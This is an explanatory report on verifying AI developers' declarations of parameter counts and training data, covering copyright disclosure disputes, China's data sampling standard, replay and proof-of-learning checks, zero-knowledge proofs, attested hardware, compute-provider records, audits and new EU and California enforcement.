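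The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that developers can't produce such lists. In *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), an EFF article republished by Techdirt, Mullin explains that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works. Software companies can register code without making it public, so a developer might have nothing to compare its files with. Web pages often don't say who owns an image or a poem. The EFF also expects the cost to fall hardest on small developers and volunteers, since large companies can hire compliance staff.

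These objections are strong against making developers work out the copyright status of everything they collect, but weaker against a rule under which the owner supplies the work and the developer searches for it. The developer would need only a searchable copy of its data, not a copyright register. The search could still miss a cropped image or a paraphrased article, and keeping and indexing trillions of tokens would cost money. If the search found nothing, the owner would have to trust the developer's report.

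*OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers not to require disclosure to copyright holders. Gray pointed to the company's agreements with news organisations and asked lawmakers to focus on specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes.

### Inspection in copyright suits

The EFF also argues that copyright owners can already go to court. A lawsuit can give them access to the training data itself, though under tight restrictions. When authors sued OpenAI, it agreed in 2024 to let their representatives inspect training data at its San Francisco office. The representatives had to use a secured computer with no internet connection and couldn't bring phones or recording devices into the room.

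The New York Times and other newspapers inspected OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI set up and controlled. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that the newspapers needed to trace how it had used their articles. The newspapers said they had lost a week's work. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

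These searches can give much clearer answers than membership tests, because an expert who finds an article in a training file doesn't have to infer its presence from the model's loss. But a search that finds nothing proves the article wasn't there only if the developer has handed over all its training data.

In September 2026, Meta faced a dispute over whether its disclosure of training data was complete. It had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. A federal judge in California said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Unlike a reader who doubts a public summary, a judge can order a company to search again and can penalise it for withholding evidence.

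Inspection in a lawsuit is too expensive and narrow to serve as a general check on developers. A copyright owner needs a live legal claim and enough money to pay lawyers and experts. The inspectors look for that owner's works and usually have to keep what they see confidential, so a regulator may learn little about the rest of the data.

### Sampling in China

China requires an assessment of the training data before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. In February 2024, a national standards committee published detailed requirements in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

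The 2024 document sets two tests. In the first, human reviewers examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable. In the second, keyword filters and classifiers check at least 10% of the collection, and at least 98% must pass. An item fails if it contains anything on a long list of prohibited material, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and it submits the results to the authorities when it registers the service.

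The test concerns prohibited content, but the same kind of sample could show what a model's data consists of. If a share p of the collection is of some kind, a random sample of n items usually gives an estimate within about

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the true share. For 4,000 items, that is at most 1.6 percentage points, however large the collection is. A reviewer could therefore settle whether a data set was "primarily" biological, as Executive Order 14110 required, without reading more than a tiny part of it.

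The reviewer's estimate would depend on which collection they sampled. In the earlier example of repeated protein sequences, sampling equal-sized pieces from the stored files would give about 9%, the sequences' share of the data set. To get 60%, their share of the tokens processed, the reviewer would have to sample from a record of the data the training program processed.

A sample of this size is a poor way to look for a particular source. If one item in a million came from a prohibited database, 4,000 random items would have only about a 0.4% chance of including one. The reviewer would need about three million items for a 95% chance of finding one, so searching the whole collection by computer would make more sense.

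The Chinese test also depends on the company's honesty when the company draws its own sample. Even if an outside reviewer drew the sample, the company could present a clean collection and train on a different one. To rule that out, the reviewer would need evidence linking the collection to the finished model.

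## Proving a training run by replay, cryptography or attested hardware

A developer could link its finished model to its training data in three ways. It could keep records that let a third party rerun parts of the training, produce a mathematical proof that it trained the model as declared, or use chips that sign statements about the software they run. Any of these could also establish the model's parameter count. In tests on two to eight chips, the first and third methods lengthened training by roughly 10% to 25%. Producing a mathematical proof of a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running the step. All three methods are better at showing that the developer used the declared data than at showing that it used no other data.

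### Rerunning parts of a training run

Training is close to deterministic. Given the same parameters, settings and data, the training program produces nearly the same new parameters every time. A verifier (the third party doing the check) can therefore test one stretch of a run without repeating the rest. The developer has to keep a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model processed it, the settings, the random seeds, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The check has four steps:

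1. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint and of the data processed since the last one, and sends the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it hasn't changed.
2. The verifier picks some segments at random, a segment being the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.
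3. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the verifier compares them with the hashes.
4. The verifier reruns each segment and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end.

If the developer knew the chosen segments in advance, it could train those honestly and invent the others. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore chooses them using a random value generated only after the developer has sent its hashes, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Once the segments are chosen, the developer can delete the checkpoints it no longer needs.

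A rerun never matches exactly, because hardware introduces tiny differences that grow over many updates. The verifier accepts a segment if

(distance between the rerun and the declared parameters) / (distance the parameters moved during the segment) < ε

where ε is a tolerance based on how much honest reruns differ. *OVIG* (2026) compares the calculated adjustments to the parameters instead, and allows for the extra differences that arise when the verifier's chips are of another type. Any tolerance leaves a dishonest developer room for small changes.

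Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. They wanted to settle who owned a model, since a thief would have the final parameters but not the training transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the original version, in which the verifier confirms that the starting parameters look random and then reruns a few segments.

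Later researchers found ways to forge transcripts. A forger could choose starting parameters that looked random but were already close to the final ones, or construct or reorder data so that each update moved the parameters toward the values it wanted. A regulator faces a harder problem than a model's owner does. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training a new model, but a developer that wants to hide its data already has the real transcript to work from, and Shavit thinks it might pay double the original cost to avoid detection.

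### Fixing the order of the data in advance

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make such forgeries impractical. They call the problem proof-of-training-data, and their solution is to make the random seed depend on the data set:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a number the developer picks to repeat an experiment with a different seed. Publicly known programs turn the seed s into the model's starting parameters and the order in which it must process the documents. Changing one character of one document produces a new seed and an unrelated order. A forger has to settle on the documents before knowing the order, so it can't design them to steer the parameters towards a target. A false data set would also produce its own order, which wouldn't fit the real checkpoints.

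To find out whether the checkpoints fit an order, the verifier relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to the text it has just processed. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on the text in question)

On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on a text, then gradually declined. A verifier with all the checkpoints can look for this peak, whereas membership tests on a finished model can only use whatever trace remains at the end of training. If M doesn't peak where it should according to the transcript, the developer probably didn't train on the declared data at that point.

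In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They used checkpoints to divide the run into 18 segments, then simulated four deceptions.

| Deception | What the dishonest developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Switches to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | The parameters jump, and overfitting to earlier data stops abruptly |
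| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints between the fifth and the last | The overfitting peaks are missing |
| Subtraction | Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Too few texts show the expected overfitting |
| Addition | Adds 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, to one segment | The parameters move unusually far, and a rerun gives a different result |

The overfitting also appeared in Pythia models of 70 million to one billion parameters and was clearer in the larger ones. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training did, not counting reruns.

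The overfitting test can show that a developer used the declared data, but it can't expose undeclared data, because a verifier can't test texts it doesn't know about. Only rerunning the training can expose undeclared data. Choi and colleagues concede that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few training segments without detection, and that their method can't yet find copyright violations.

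The verifier also has to see the data, the code and the parameters, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the only things the developer gives the verifier outside the cluster are hashes. Someone would have to build that cluster with chips that can reproduce the developer's work.

Protection against forgery that relies on hashing the training data beforehand doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during the run. This is a large gap, since much of the recent growth in capability has come from reinforcement learning.

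### How many reruns are enough

If a share f of a run's segments is false and the verifier reruns k segments chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

This gives the following results, assuming that a rerun always exposes a false segment.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 reruns | 60 reruns | 300 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
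| 5% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

A developer that trained on 15 trillion tokens but declared 30 trillion would have to invent half of its segments, and rerunning ten segments would almost certainly expose this. The developer couldn't misstate the parameter count, because the verifier could count the parameters in any checkpoint. Replay is therefore well suited to rules about size and total tokens. It is much worse at catching a developer that put an undeclared database into one segment in a thousand, which 60 reruns would miss 94% of the time.

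A longer training run doesn't require more reruns, but each rerun takes more compute. Training the model in the earlier example, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took 4.4 million chip-hours. If checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments, each rerun takes 4,400 chip-hours, and 60 reruns take 6% of the original compute. With 10,000 segments, 60 reruns would take only 0.6%, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. At 12 bytes per parameter (a precise copy of each parameter and two running averages), each checkpoint takes up 840 gigabytes, so 10,000 would take up 8.4 million gigabytes. Choi and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer reruns a chosen segment and saves checkpoints at shorter intervals, and the verifier then picks a smaller piece of that segment to rerun.

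*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of this storage by checking the run while it is in progress. For every update, a program on the developer's machine records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after. Each entry is signed and linked to the previous one, so nobody can remove or insert an update later without breaking the chain. The program also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. Afterwards, anyone with the starting model can check the record on a single processor core.

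On a two-billion-parameter model trained on two chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected nearly all data substitutions large enough to corrupt a model in the way earlier research had described. Because the record covers every update, a verifier can check either that the developer used a given text or that it left the text out. The check compares exact fingerprints, so it would presumably miss a paraphrase.

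A developer could still hide some training data if each false update has only a 1% chance of being replayed. The probability that m false updates all go unnoticed is 0.99^m. Suppose each update processes four million tokens. A developer that put undeclared data into 100 updates could hide up to 400 million tokens, with a 37% chance of escaping detection. With 300 updates, it could hide up to 1.2 billion tokens, but the chance of escaping would fall to 5%. Either amount is tiny compared with 15 trillion tokens, but could include thousands of books.

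The weak point is the recording program, which runs on hardware the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't imitate or change it. That assumption seems reasonable for their main purpose, helping researchers trust one another's published results. But a company facing a large fine would have more reason and more money to imitate or change the program.

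### Accounting for every chip

Even a perfect transcript covers only the run that the developer declares. Under Shavit's scheme, chip owners would have to account for the rest of their computing. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy. An inspector would later collect the hashes from a sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a training transcript leading to each one. An international chip register would stop owners from hiding chips.

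The sampling formula also gives the number of inspections. Take a company with 100,000 H100 chips and a rule against unapproved runs above 10^25 operations. At the speed Shavit assumes, performing 10^25 operations in 30 days occupies about 3,860 chips, or 3.9% of the total. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one after a month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence, and 62 inspections a month are enough for a 90% chance of finding some:

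1 − (1 − 0.037)^62 ≈ 0.90

Snapshots the firmware takes during the first 10^25 operations would not prove a violation, because the run is still within the limit. The calculation therefore applies to a run that reaches twice the limit.

Smaller runs take many more inspections to find. For runs the size of GPT-3's, at 3.14 × 10^23 operations, Shavit puts the number at 24,300 inspections a year for the same company. He estimates that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of around 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

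Chipmakers would have to build much of this first. The firmware would need to locate a program's parameters in memory and distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling. Shavit sees no reliable way to make that distinction yet, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may also lack the necessary security features.

Monitoring a whole data centre might be easier than monitoring each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving the data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. For a rule about data, this would detect an undeclared data set entering the data centre, but not one already inside when monitoring began.

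Baker and colleagues describe another option: comparing the compute needed for the declared workloads with the total estimated from power sensors. Replay would help because a verifier that reruns segments on the same kind of chip can measure how long they take instead of assuming how efficiently the chips ran. If the declared run needed only three million of the 4.4 million chip-hours, the developer would have to explain the rest.

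### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies this to training with a system called Kaizen. The developer first commits to a data set and a model by publishing fingerprints of both that it can't later change. It then proves that correct training on that data produces that model. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or the model, but does learn the training procedure, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes is often a trade secret.

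To construct the proof, the developer rewrites each training step as equations between whole numbers. Matrix multiplications become large sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier test such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula, which halves the number of remaining terms. A sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a developer that started with a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. For functions that are hard to write as sums, the developer proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a published table.

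The verifier can check a proof quickly, but the developer needs a very long time to produce it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are fast because they use 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while the numbers in these proofs may be 256 bits long. They also say the proof has to cover every intermediate value, which for one fine-tuning step on a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. Tan, Gascón and colleagues add that existing proofs cover the whole training process, so the work grows in proportion to the number of updates.

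Systems that prove full updates, such as Kaizen and *zkDL* (2023), have handled only small networks. To reach larger models, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves only the training of an adapter, which leaves the model's original parameters fixed. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the finished model's performance rather than its training, using texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the parameters.

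| System | What the developer proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full update | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One full update | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One adapter update | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The main operations in scoring a 512-token text | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The largest model for which Xia and colleagues list a proof of training updates has 13 billion parameters, and the proof took about a thousand times as long as the update itself. Proving a thousand adapter updates would take one and a half to three days, which a company might accept for a short fine-tuning job. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of only 17 to 31 seconds per adapter update, and a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second.

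The pre-training run in the earlier example took about eleven days on 16,384 chips. If proving it took a thousand times as long, the same chips would need 30 years, and proving updates to all the parameters would probably take more computation than proving updates to an adapter. Liang and colleagues call proving pre-training impractical with current techniques. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang whose title asserts that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but the systems Xia and colleagues review include no run of that size. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that even for a small network, replay by a trusted auditor took far less computation than Kaizen's proof.

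A proof covering every update from a random start to the final parameters would be the best available evidence that no undeclared data went into the model. A single undeclared update would lead to different parameters, so the developer couldn't prove that the declared updates produced them. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised data set without proving each step, which saves a great deal of work but seems to leave more room for undeclared data.

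Because the data stays hidden, a regulator can't learn from a proof of training alone what kind of data the developer used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that addresses this. The developer first proves that the committed model came from the committed data. Auditors can then ask the developer to compute any function of the data and prove that the answer is correct. A regulator could ask for the number of tokens, or the share that are protein sequences, without seeing the data.

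Proving a model's size takes much less computation. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer and the auditor both know the architecture, and the developer proves that its committed parameters fit it. The auditor can then calculate the parameter count without seeing the parameters. Related systems prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, so a hosting company that secretly served a different model couldn't produce a valid proof. Xia and colleagues report that the company Attestable does this for Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on one H100.

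### Chips that sign for what they run

The "confidential" cloud services mentioned earlier rely on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the operator can't read or alter. Its hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about the software it loaded. A verifier could use this to check a training run as follows:

1. The verifier reviews the training program and computes its hash.
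2. The developer starts the machines in confidential mode. The hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the two hashes match.
4. The program trains the model. It hashes the data it reads, counts the tokens, and at the end issues a signed report with these figures, the parameter count and a hash of the finished model.

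The hardware's signature covers only the software present at the start. The verifier learns about the data only if the developer has written the training program to record it. The review matters because a program that accepted extra files during the run without recording them would also have a valid attestation.

Attested hardware keeps the data secret and requires far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares training two language models on eight Nvidia B200 chips with confidential mode on and off. With it on, a training step took 13% longer for a dense model with 41 billion parameters (15.8 seconds instead of 13.95) and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion. Nearly all the extra time went into encrypting the traffic between chips. The dense model's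 slowdown rose to 24% when it used 8-bit arithmetic.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured a single machine. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, which would fill 2,048 such machines. In confidential mode, the chips can't use the fast direct route between machines, so data must pass through the main processors at each end. Nobody has published the overhead for a run on thousands of chips, but it could be well above 13%. A newer hardware standard should eventually restore the direct route.

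The verifier also has to trust Nvidia and Intel, because the signatures depend on their keys. Ansari lists attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, that broke the protection of an earlier Intel design. Asad and Grunseid assume the hardware is secure and measure only the overhead.

Confidential computing normally protects a customer from the company that runs the machines. When attestation is used to check a developer that trains in its own data centre, the likely attacker is the developer, which has unlimited physical access to the machines. Shavit writes that hardware experts generally expect such an owner to be able to defeat these protections, but usually only by causing physical damage that an inspector could find. Attestation is more convincing when an independent cloud company holds the hardware.

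A signed report from a sealed run that started from random weights would be good evidence that no other data influenced the model with that hash. It would not show what the developer did on chips with confidential mode off, or whether it trained a second model elsewhere.

### Runs that start from an existing model

All three methods show how a model changed between a starting point and an end point. If the starting point is random, the declared data accounts for everything the model learned, but if it is an existing model, earlier data may also have shaped the result. Shavit warns that a developer could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, to keep every declared run below a threshold. He would require each run to start from parameters that a public random-number program generates from a short seed.

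That would rule out a common practice, since developers often continue training their own earlier models. They could instead link the transcripts. In the earlier example, a model's first version used 15 trillion tokens and its second used 5 trillion more. The verifier would confirm that the second run's starting hash equals the first run's final hash, check both runs, and record a total of 20 trillion tokens.

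A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has no transcript of that model's original training. In Liu and Sharma's system, the verifier receives the complete starting state, while OVIG ties the run to a declared starting model. Both systems can show what the company added to a model such as Llama 3.1, but not what Meta trained it on. Proofs of adapter training have the same limit because adapter training leaves the original parameters unchanged. The verifier can still confirm which model the company started from by comparing the starting model's hash with that of the published files.

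### How close the methods are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated both attested workloads and proof-of-training as requiring research and development, a category for technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Later tests have made part of that assessment outdated. Ansari relied on a source that said confidential mode didn't yet support several AI chips at once, but Asad and Grunseid have since used it on eight chips. Liu and Sharma's replay system also works, at least on models with up to two billion parameters. But neither test involved thousands of chips or a developer with the resources of a large company or a state.

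Baker and colleagues say that for replay, researchers still need better tests for code and data designed to pass a partial rerun, and governments need small clusters that both sides can physically secure. For attested hardware, they call for a way to confirm that a manufactured chip matches its published design, and for open, heavily vetted designs for the chips' security features. They think hardware inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but external devices could work with chips companies already own.

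Some proposals for international agreements already include methods that this research has not yet made practical. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four include cryptographic proof of training and three include rerunning declared workloads. Ansari estimates that the hardware such agreements need would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread enough. Ansari also argues that the hardware needn't be tamper-proof, so long as tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification.

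## Reporting arrangements that would make the numbers checkable

A regulator can ask a developer to declare its parameter count and training data, and can back up that declaration with penalties, a compute provider's records, an audit or proof of the training run. EU law already requires developers to document both numbers, but none of the laws described here requires outsiders to check them routinely. An outsider could check a parameter count with little more than brief access to the model's files, but checking training data would take an audit of files and logs, and a determined developer might still deceive the auditor.

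### Declaration alone

Under the AI Act, a developer's technical documentation must state "the architecture and number of parameters", along with the type and origin of the training data and the number of data points. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. Developers enter the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures, and the size of the training data in a unit they define, such as tokens. They keep the form and hand it over only when the AI Office asks.

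The form leaves some counting problems unresolved. The developer of the mixture-of-experts model described earlier, which has 202 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones, would enter 2.0 × 10^11. A regulator would also have to ask for the active count to calculate the model's compute. The developer of the Commission's model G could presumably enter either the 61 billion tokens it collected or the 10 trillion it processed.

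*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each government keep a central database of leading models. Developers would file an entry before releasing a model and confirm or update it twice a year.

| Entry | What the developer would report | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total parameters, and the average number active over a wide range of inputs | Total within 10% of the true value |
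| Amount of data | Number of tokens | Within 5% of the correct value |
| Kind of data | Categories from a list, such as text, images or biological data | None given |
| Compute | Operations, including fine-tuning and other later training | Within 10% of an independent assessment |

McKernon and colleagues' proposal specifies which parameters to count. It would also identify any model trained on biological data, but only through a checkbox, which doesn't show whether the data was "primarily" biological. They left out the sources and copyright status of the data, at least at first, because they expected developers to resist detailed questions.

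The margins need more work. Anyone with the files can count total parameters exactly, so a 10% margin mainly helps developers near a threshold, who could declare a 110-billion-parameter model as 99 billion. The margin would make more sense for the average number of active parameters, which depends on the inputs. The margins can also conflict, because a developer that understated parameters (N) by 10% and training tokens (D) by 5% would satisfy both rules, but its compute estimate, 6ND, would be 14.5% too low, outside the margin for compute.

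If a regulator relies on declarations alone, a developer can declare any model size that is consistent with its other entries. Declarations are still worth having because they commit the developer to a figure that later evidence may contradict. For example, an outside estimate of a model's size is more useful when there is a declared number to compare it with.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

Penalties deter false declarations only if developers expect someone to find out. McKernon and colleagues recommend fines based on annual turnover, but their main sanction is to ban businesses from using unregistered models. A customer could easily check whether a model was registered, but not whether its declared parameter count was true. The sanction would therefore work much better against missing entries than against false ones.

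One precedent is Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion in US penalties for installing software that cheated emissions tests. Its cars had passed the official tests for years before university researchers measured their exhaust on the road. Outsiders have no equally good way to measure a closed model's parameter count or training data.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. But if the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected fine is at most €6 million. A developer that would save more than that by staying under a threshold has a financial reason to lie.

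The Commission first used its power to formally request information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models.

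Some of the questions concerned training data. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission contacted developers that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then risks a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents.

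None of these accounts mentions anyone asking about parameter counts or running an evaluation to check one. The AI Office may have asked in private, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that it relies mainly on dialogue with developers and uses formal powers only when dialogue is not enough. Uuk also summarises an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results.

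Employees can make false figures more likely to be discovered. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a confidential tool that people who work with model developers can now use to report possible violations of the AI Act. Since the Act requires developers to document the parameter count, an employee could report a false one.

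California's protection is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added rules to the state's Labor Code that protect whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. SB 53 doesn't require a parameter or token count, so misstating one isn't in itself a violation. Hiding that a model had passed 10^26 operations could be, because the developer would be avoiding duties that apply above that threshold. But the rules may not protect the engineers who know the compute figure.

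Whistleblowers are probably more likely to expose a false parameter count than a hidden data source. Everyone who loads a model onto chips has to know roughly how large it is, while only a few people may know where a particular training dataset came from.

### Matching the declaration to a provider's records

In this arrangement, the developer declares its model's parameter count and the amount of training data, the compute provider reports the developer's chip-hours, and the regulator checks whether the two reports are consistent. The provider reveals who the developer is, which chips it rented and when, but no code or data. A US rule proposed in 2024 would have required cloud companies to report some foreign customers' training runs, but it never took effect.

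Suppose a provider's records show 6.3 × 10^24 operations, all of which went into training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The developer declares the correct number of tokens but only 20 billion parameters:

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 operations

The provider's figure is 3.5 times the declared one, which is within Egan and Heim's range of two to four times for honest development, so the declaration passes. The regulator would expect the same figures from an honest developer that trained a 20-billion-parameter model and used the rest of its compute for experiments. At 15 trillion tokens, a regulator that allowed a fourfold gap would accept any declared size down to 17.5 billion parameters.

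A developer whose bill includes real experiments can't understate its parameter count by as much. If its experiments took as much compute as the final run, the provider would record 1.26 × 10^25 operations, seven times the compute of the declared run, and the declaration would fail. The developer would have to declare at least 35 billion parameters to pass.

The developer could get around this by running its experiments with a different provider, so the regulator needs records from every provider. Egan and Heim want providers to work with one another and with the government to limit evasion. They also ask the US government for guidance on how antitrust law applies when providers share information.

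### A list of large workloads

A regulator could narrow the gap by requiring the developer to list every large workload, with its dates, machines and compute, and checking that the list adds up to the bill. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the developer in the example would have to account for these chip-hours:

| Workload | Operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Declared final run | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.26 million |
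| Everything else | 4.5 × 10^24 | 3.16 million |
| Total in the provider's records | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.42 million |

On 6,000 chips, the declared run would have taken about nine days, but the provider's network logs would show a single job running for a month. To explain the difference, the developer could claim that its chips ran at only 11% of their peak speed, but the usual range for language models is 20% to 60%.

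Suppose the regulator lets developers leave 10% of the billed compute off the list, to cover small experiments. Unless the developer invents a workload, it must declare at least 5.7 × 10^24 operations for the final run, which corresponds to 63 billion parameters at 15 trillion tokens. It can then understate the model's size by at most a factor of about 1.1, compared with 3.5 before. Uncertainty about utilisation would allow a larger understatement unless the provider had measured it.

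Inventing a workload is harder but possible. The developer could list a discarded model with 50 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, which would account for exactly the missing 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The regulator could discourage this by making developers keep the final parameters of every listed run, so that an inspector could ask to see the discarded model. The inspector could also detect the lie from the network logs if they show one long job where the list has two.

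Even a complete list constrains only the product of parameter count and training tokens (N × D). The earlier false declaration of 35 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would match the total compute exactly, leaving none unexplained. The list also doesn't help check what kind of data was used.

### The precedent in banking

Egan and Heim base their scheme on the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. US banks must also report large cash transactions, and their record on this suggests that a reporting duty needs visible enforcement. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, but compliance was low for years. In 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks, and paid a fine of $500,000. Other banks then came forward and admitted unreported transactions.

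The fine was about 0.04% of the unreported sum, so the other banks were probably reacting to the prospect of prosecution and bad publicity more than to the amount. Even a small first penalty for a false declaration about an AI model might have a similar effect.

Bank customers avoided the reports required for cash transactions above $10,000 by splitting their money into smaller deposits, and Congress made that a crime in 1986. A law that relied on compute providers' records would need a similar ban on splitting a training run among accounts or providers to avoid a report.

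The comparison between banks and compute providers works better for compute than for parameter count or training data. A provider meters chip-hours itself, just as a bank counts cash. A customer's parameter count is more like the source of the cash, which a bank learns mainly from the customer.

### Audits with access to files and logs

An auditor who can open a model's files can count its parameters in minutes and use the count to check the provider's other records. Suppose the provider has declared 35 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, but the auditor counts 70 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.26 × 10^25 operations, twice what the provider recorded, so the token count must be wrong too.

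Once the auditor knows the parameter count, they can estimate the number of training tokens from the provider's compute figure. If utilisation could be between 20% and 60%, the chip-hours in the example correspond to about 7 to 22 trillion tokens. To apply a threshold of 10 trillion tokens, the auditor would need measured utilisation or the training logs.

With the stored files and a record of what the training program processed, the auditor can sample the data to see what kinds it contains and search it for particular sources. The developer has to show the auditor its most valuable secrets, but the auditor could limit its report to the regulator to a number or a yes or no.

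False declarations about data are the most likely to go undetected in an audit. A developer could train on one dataset, then present a clean one with a matching false log, or it could leave out a whole training run. Regulators could make this harder with little extra work by having developers file hashes of their data, logs and checkpoints during training. The developer couldn't then change the files unnoticed, but it could still hash false ones from the start. An auditor would have to rerun parts of the training to discover that.

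### The new audit laws

California passed two laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither requires anyone to check a model's size or training data. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits.

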